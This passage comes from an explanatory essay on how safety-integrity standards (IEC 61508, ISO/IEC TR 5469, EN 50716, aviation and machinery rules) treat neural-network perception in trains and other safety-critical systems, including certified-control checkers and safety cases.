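A missed signal is dangerous only if the train may continue when it detects nothing. Designers can instead make the train stop unless it has evidence that it may proceed. A missed or rejected detection then causes a delay. The reactor trip works on the same principle, since its valves close if the power fails.

This means that the train needs a confirmed permission at every signal shown on the map, and that the permission soon expires. One version of Jackson and colleagues' lane-line system has such a time limit. Its checker accepts only images taken within the last 0.8 seconds and stops the car if no certificate arrives for that long. In the shunting yard, a similar limit would have stopped the train when it could no longer confirm that a signal still gave permission, as long as it had room to brake.

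To rule out obstacles, the network has to provide evidence that the track is clear. A report of no detections is not enough, because the network would produce the same report if it had missed a person. The lidar certificate therefore requires beams that cover the whole cross-section of the lane. An obstacle that the network misses either leaves a gap in this coverage or adds points that are too close, and the checker can detect both.

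CLEARSY (2026) takes a similar approach, without a neural network, in a system for the ECOTRAIN light rail shuttle. A radar scans a section of track and compares the result with a reference image. If it finds anything abnormal, it reports the track as occupied, so it does not need to recognise the object. The comparison works because the radar always watches the same stretch of track, whereas the view from a moving train changes constantly.

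### Faults, deceptive scenes and needless stops

Certified control removes the network from the safety argument, but the argument still depends on the sensors. A signature proves that a reading came from the scanner, not that the reading is correct. If a beam strikes a mirror-like surface and travels on, the scanner can report a longer clear path than there is. CLEARSY's two cameras provide some protection, because the path found in one image will match the rails in the other only if both cameras work and point the right way. Two cameras would not help if the scene were deceptive. On a line with several tracks, for example, the network could propose the neighbouring track, which also has two rails 1,435 millimetres apart. The controller therefore needs to get the train's route from the signalling system.

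Stricter rules catch more deceptive scenes but cause more stops. Roßbach and Leuschel show a wrong detection that satisfied every rule for a stop signal. A tolerance of less than 8 degrees instead of 18 would have excluded it, but would also reject more real signals seen at a slant.

The rules are harder to satisfy at longer distances. The train needs 860 metres to stop from 120 kilometres an hour, and ruling out obstacles wider than 30 centimetres at that distance would require lidar beams no more than 0.02 degrees apart. Each beam also has to hit something beyond the stopping distance, because a beam that goes into open sky returns no reading and so gives no evidence that the path is clear. Longer permissions would prevent some stops when a few images fail the check, but every extra second adds 33 metres to the distance that has to be clear.

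The checker is simple enough to be a candidate for the possibly perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, provided that the assessor's doubt covers its rules as well as its code. Engineers would still have to test those rules against real obstacles, and demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁴ per encounter would again take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. But they could test whether any certificate would pass with the obstacle present, not just the one the current network submits. The results would then remain valid after developers retrain the network, as long as the sensors, rules and line stay the same.

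## How standards treat a claim for a learned component

A SIL claim needs evidence that an assessor accepts, and assessors work from standards. Under IEC 61508, a hazard and risk analysis sets the SIL that a safety function needs. The developers must then show that they have met every relevant requirement for that level, and an independent assessor examines their evidence. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. Many suppliers also obtain a certificate from a certification body, but the IEC does not issue certificates or take responsibility for those that others issue.

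This works for conventional software because the standard lists methods that developers can follow. The 2010 edition has no such list for neural networks, and the software part mentions AI in only one table row.

### The row on artificial intelligence

Table A.2 in Part 3 rates techniques for designing a program's architecture at each SIL. It rates "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices.

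This row covers a narrow use of AI, though engineers sometimes read it as a general ban. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI that helps a running system forecast faults, correct them and supervise itself. For example, software might detect a drifting pressure transmitter in the reactor trip and replace its reading with an estimate. A network that detects obstacles in camera images does a different job. Developers may still use a technique with this rating if they explain their reasons and the assessor agrees.

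Deleting the row would change little, because many of the other requirements in Part 3 don't fit a network either. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) draws on an analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues to identify the problems. Developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. They must also show that their tests cover every requirement, but most of a network's requirements are only implicit in its training images. Reviewers can't read the weights as they would read a program.

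Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests have run. For the reactor trip, this shows whether they have tried pressures both above and below the limit. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a test on a single random image can run most of its code but reveal almost nothing about its behaviour.

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, attributes the difficulty to deep learning systems being too complex to describe fully. This is not quite right for a frozen network, because its weights and arithmetic describe it completely, but engineers still lack a description of its behaviour that they can compare with a requirement.

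### Three classes of technology

In January 2024, IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a joint technical report on the problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. A technical report offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. This one sorts AI components into three classes:

- In class I, developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards. TR 5469 gives the example of the C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations.
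- In class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that supply the missing assurance. The small reactor network would be a good candidate if engineers had a proof for every input in the danger zone.
- In class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. An obstacle detector that alone decides whether a train brakes on an open line probably belongs here.

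TR 5469 states that most deep learning models will probably fall into class II or III. The class depends on the available evidence as well as on the technology, so the same type of network could be class II in one application and class III in another. A new verification method could also move a component from class III to class II.

The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe what the AI does. The examples here apply its definitions to the reactor and the train:

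| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers the train's brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for faults in the trip's transmitters |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the trip's code |
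| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions by the function | A language model that helps to write the code for an operator's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that runs the reactor and so causes demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A network on an isolated computer that forecasts product quality |

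Under TR 5469, existing standards apply to class I at every usage level and to all three classes at level D. Developers have to assemble an appropriate set of requirements for class II at levels A to C, and the report offers no solution for class III at those levels. Levels A to C allow learning only before the system enters service, so a network used at those levels has to be frozen.

This is surprisingly strict towards designs in which a simple checker can override the network. The network that runs the reactor is level C, because TR 5469 lists AI that changes the demand rate as an example of that level. If the network is also class III, the scheme provides no way to use it, even though the safety claim rests on the trip.

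Developers could respond by demonstrating a limit on the network's dangerous errors, for instance with the 30 plant-years of operation discussed earlier, and arguing that this makes the network class II for that purpose. Or they could build the trip to withstand constant demands and argue that the network can no longer affect safety, which would put it at level D. ISO and IEC present the scheme only as an example, so an assessor can accept either argument.

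### How developers would fill the gaps

For class II, TR 5469 describes how to derive the missing requirements. Developers consider three stages separately: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs in service. For each stage they go through the same steps:

1. Name the properties that the stage should have.
2. Break each property down into topics.
3. Choose methods that address each topic.
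4. Set criteria for accepting the results.

One property of the train's training data might be that the images represent the line. The topics could include light and weather, and a method could be to compare the images with records of conditions on the line. The criterion might then be a minimum number of encounters at dusk. All the criteria must fit into an overall argument that the risk is acceptable.

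The procedure gives the argument a clear structure, but the developers have to supply the numbers, such as how many encounters at dusk would be enough for SIL 4. They can't choose a looser target either, because the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the same level of safety whether or not the system contains AI.

In an annex, ISO and IEC go through the method tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508 row by row and consider most of the methods suitable for AI components too. These include probabilistic testing, provided that developers define a target probability and specify the test set systematically. Coding standards suit the libraries but hardly the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system, though it is possible for parts of one. The row on AI for fault correction is marked "under review".

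Some of these judgements are doubtful. The annex rules out stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory between inputs, as inappropriate for AI, but a frozen network that processes each image separately is stateless. The annex also accepts several differently trained networks that monitor one another or vote. Nagao and Machida's measurements of error overlap suggest that this arrangement would need much stronger evidence than a statement that the networks differ.

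### The third edition

IEC is now bringing the three classes into IEC 61508. A clause in the 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that follows on from TR 5469. The clause does not mention class III.

A note adds that engineers can apply a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A computer could therefore meet the hardware requirements for SIL 4 while running a class III network. The computer's rating would limit how often hardware faults corrupt the network's calculations, but not how often the network misses an obstacle.

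The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. In the scope clause, IEC states that the standard applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon with no further verb. Read literally, the clause includes all three classes and contradicts Part 1. IEC may have left out a phrase excluding classes II and III, or the condition about TS 22440. The two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the class definitions, which suggests that the editors had not yet made them consistent.

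IEC explains in the foreword to the same draft that its provisions on AI only refer to external guidance, so even on the broadest reading, Part 3 would not describe how to develop a network.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on IEC's Parts 1, 3 and 4 closed on 13 November, but in mid-November IEC still listed all three as in development, without a result. Assessors in December 2026 are therefore still using the 2010 edition.

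The final text appears to keep the draft's approach to AI. IEC summarises the change to Part 1 in nearly the same words as before, and Part 4 now defines the three classes. However, IEC's list of revisions to Part 3 no longer includes the item that limited AI to external references. IEC may have rewritten the provision, or it may only have considered the item unnecessary. The public summary omits the detailed scope clause, so it does not show whether IEC has corrected the ambiguous sentence.

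TS 22440 is further behind. Its part with examples of application was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the requirements in TS 22440 are not ready when the third edition appears, Part 1 will direct developers of class II components to a document that isn't yet final.

### Railways

In the railway software standard EN 50716, the grade below SIL 1 is called basic integrity. Thomas and Conrad expect that careful work on data, requirements and testing could bring a learned component to about this grade, or perhaps to an initial SIL. No assessor has confirmed this estimate. For anything higher, they rely on other parts of the system, such as conventional checkers, maps and dissimilar channels.

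One of their proposals is to divide the operating domain into many small parts, such as a person beside a straight track at dusk, and write a requirement and tests for each. This would partly restore the missing link between requirements and tests, but it would not help with an obstacle left off the list.

It is also unclear how safe obstacle detection has to be. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis in which targets for automated driving functions range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The research project safe.trAIn considers a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate.

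A 1 per cent miss rate would not meet even SIL 1 on a line where a train meets an obstacle every 100 hours. On the well-fenced line, the same rate would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

A target based on human drivers depends on which estimate of their performance regulators use. Some analysts simply assume that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours, which sets a demanding standard. But a study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. If regulators used that figure as the reference, obstacle detection would need far less than SIL 4.

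*Railway Applications*, an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716 from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It would not make approval easier, because developers of a learned function that needs a SIL would have to build the software for the model and the training algorithm to the existing standard, and take extra measures to ensure the integrity of the training process and its result.

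CENELEC names four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve with current techniques or those in development:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software
- confirming that the network has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning

CENELEC goes too far in claiming that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, cannot supplement tests of trained software. Verification tools have already used it to prove properties of small collision avoidance networks. The objection is much stronger for a large camera network, because engineers have no formula for what such a tool should prove.

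The amendment is more permissive about AI as a tool. CENELEC says the table discouraging AI in safety software does not apply directly to support tools or to producing source code. Engineers could therefore use a language model to draft code for a SIL 4 function, as long as the tool and the code meet the standard's other requirements.

### Aviation

Aviation software has assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. Guidance from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, initially limits learned components to level C and below. Level C covers software whose failure could have major consequences, but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. The usual limit for such failures is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which equals the upper limit for SIL 1 and is a thousand times looser than the upper limit for SIL 4. The comparison is approximate because an assurance level prescribes development work, not a failure rate.

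Dmitriev and colleagues designed an airport sign classifier to meet level C, using two dissimilar networks. The design is a case study, not an approved product. It depends on the two networks seldom making the same mistake, an assumption that is easier to support for a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ than for one of 10⁻⁸.

Thomas and Conrad consider aviation and road transport ahead of railways in writing rules for learned components. But ED-324, an aviation standard planned for late 2024, had not appeared by January 2025.

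### Machinery

The new EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. According to Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, it requires an outside body to assess certain components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. They read this as covering only systems that continue to learn in use, so it would not apply to a frozen network.

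A frozen network may need an outside assessment for another reason. Suppose that it stops a circular saw when a hand comes too close. The regulation separately lists devices that detect people, and the manufacturer may need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard covers the product. (A harmonised standard is one that manufacturers can follow to gain a presumption that they comply with the law.)

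Under the EU's AI Act as it stood in 2025, such an assessment would also make the network a high-risk system, with duties in areas such as risk management, data and human oversight. The same saw could therefore fall into a stricter or looser legal category depending on whether a committee had finished the relevant standard.

Neither law gives the network a SIL. Some manufacturers already use AI for assistance functions in machines, according to Wolny and colleagues, who describe its use for safety functions as a future possibility. Even that use would not be a test of SIL 4, because IEC 62061, the functional safety standard for machinery, stops at SIL 3.

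### What a certificate covers

As of December 2026, no certification body appears to have publicly certified a neural network at SIL 2 or above. Suppliers don't publish every certificate, so an unpublished one could exist. But Thomas and Conrad knew of no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry, and a certifier would need some agreed basis for its decision.

Some products that run neural networks are certified. TR 5469 describes TensorRT, a tool that converts a trained model into a program for a graphics processor, as certified. Such a certificate can support the claim that the computer carries out the network's calculations correctly, but a network that mistakes a fallen tree for part of the embankment will still do so after a certified tool converts it.

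A certificate for a checker covers only the checker. CLEARSY's safety controller, for example, could in principle receive a SIL, but the network whose paths it checks would still have none.

Strictly, a network on its own could not have a final SIL. In the draft of Part 1, IEC states that the standard can apply to parts of a safety function but assigns no final SIL to a part. The SIL belongs to the complete function, from the camera to the brakes. Engineers grade a single component by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, according to how well its development guards against systematic failures. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 AI camera" should therefore be able to say which function has the SIL and whether the network's missed detections count as failures of that function.

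A certificate for a network would also have to specify a frozen version and an operating domain. The National Academies argue that systems in open environments must keep adapting as they encounter new kinds of objects, and each update would produce an uncertified network. TR 5469 recommends planning for updates with a protocol that sets out what will trigger a change and what the developers must then do, which would make recertification more orderly.

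### Safety cases as an alternative

A safety case could provide the missing agreed basis. Developers start with a top-level claim, such as that the train detects obstacles often enough on a given line, and divide it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Wolny and colleagues find that researchers broadly agree this is the best available approach for AI. They also note that machinery standards and IEC 61508 had not adopted it, although IEC's 2025 draft mentions a safety case as one way to show conformity.

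There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Wolny and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also disagree about how to structure a safety case. One popular method splits a claim of sufficient safety into two claims, that the training data are sufficient and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how correct the model is, and vice versa, so an assessor can't judge the two claims separately.

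For the train, a failure limit per encounter would avoid some of this vagueness by putting a number in the top-level claim. The developers would then have to show how the data, the tests and the checker together support that number. Certifiers might still disagree about whether the argument is strong enough.

### Whether AI needs its own integrity scale

Some engineers propose a separate measure for learned components, called AI-SIL. Developers first separate a function's learned parts from its conventional ones. They then combine the function's SIL with the complexity of the learned component's input and output to determine how rigorously to develop that component. At the same SIL, a camera network with millions of inputs would need more rigorous development than a reactor network with two.

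Such a scale would give developers of neural networks the instructions they need for collecting data, labelling images and testing, like those IEC 61508 gives for conventional software. Without them, each assessor has to decide what is enough, and two assessors may reach different answers about the same network. A railway could also use the scale to specify in a contract how carefully a supplier must work.

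Nobody knows what failure rate a given amount of rigour achieves. Short's service record offers some evidence for conventional railway equipment, but there is no similar evidence linking a method of collecting images to a rate of missed obstacles. A network could therefore earn the highest grade for its development and still consistently fail to detect fallen trees.

A grade for a component also doesn't specify where the component is used, although the same frozen network can meet the SIL 4 failure limit on one line and exceed it on another. Input complexity can be a poor guide to whether a network needs a grade, because even a very complex network may not need one if a simple checker can catch every dangerous error.

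Buyers could also easily mistake "AI-SIL 4" for SIL 4. A separate scale would be useful if it graded development methods, much as systematic capability does now. It should not replace the limit on dangerous failures, which protects the same passengers whether the software is programmed or trained. A certificate could state both the grade for the network's development and the failure limit that the developers have demonstrated for a particular version on a particular line.
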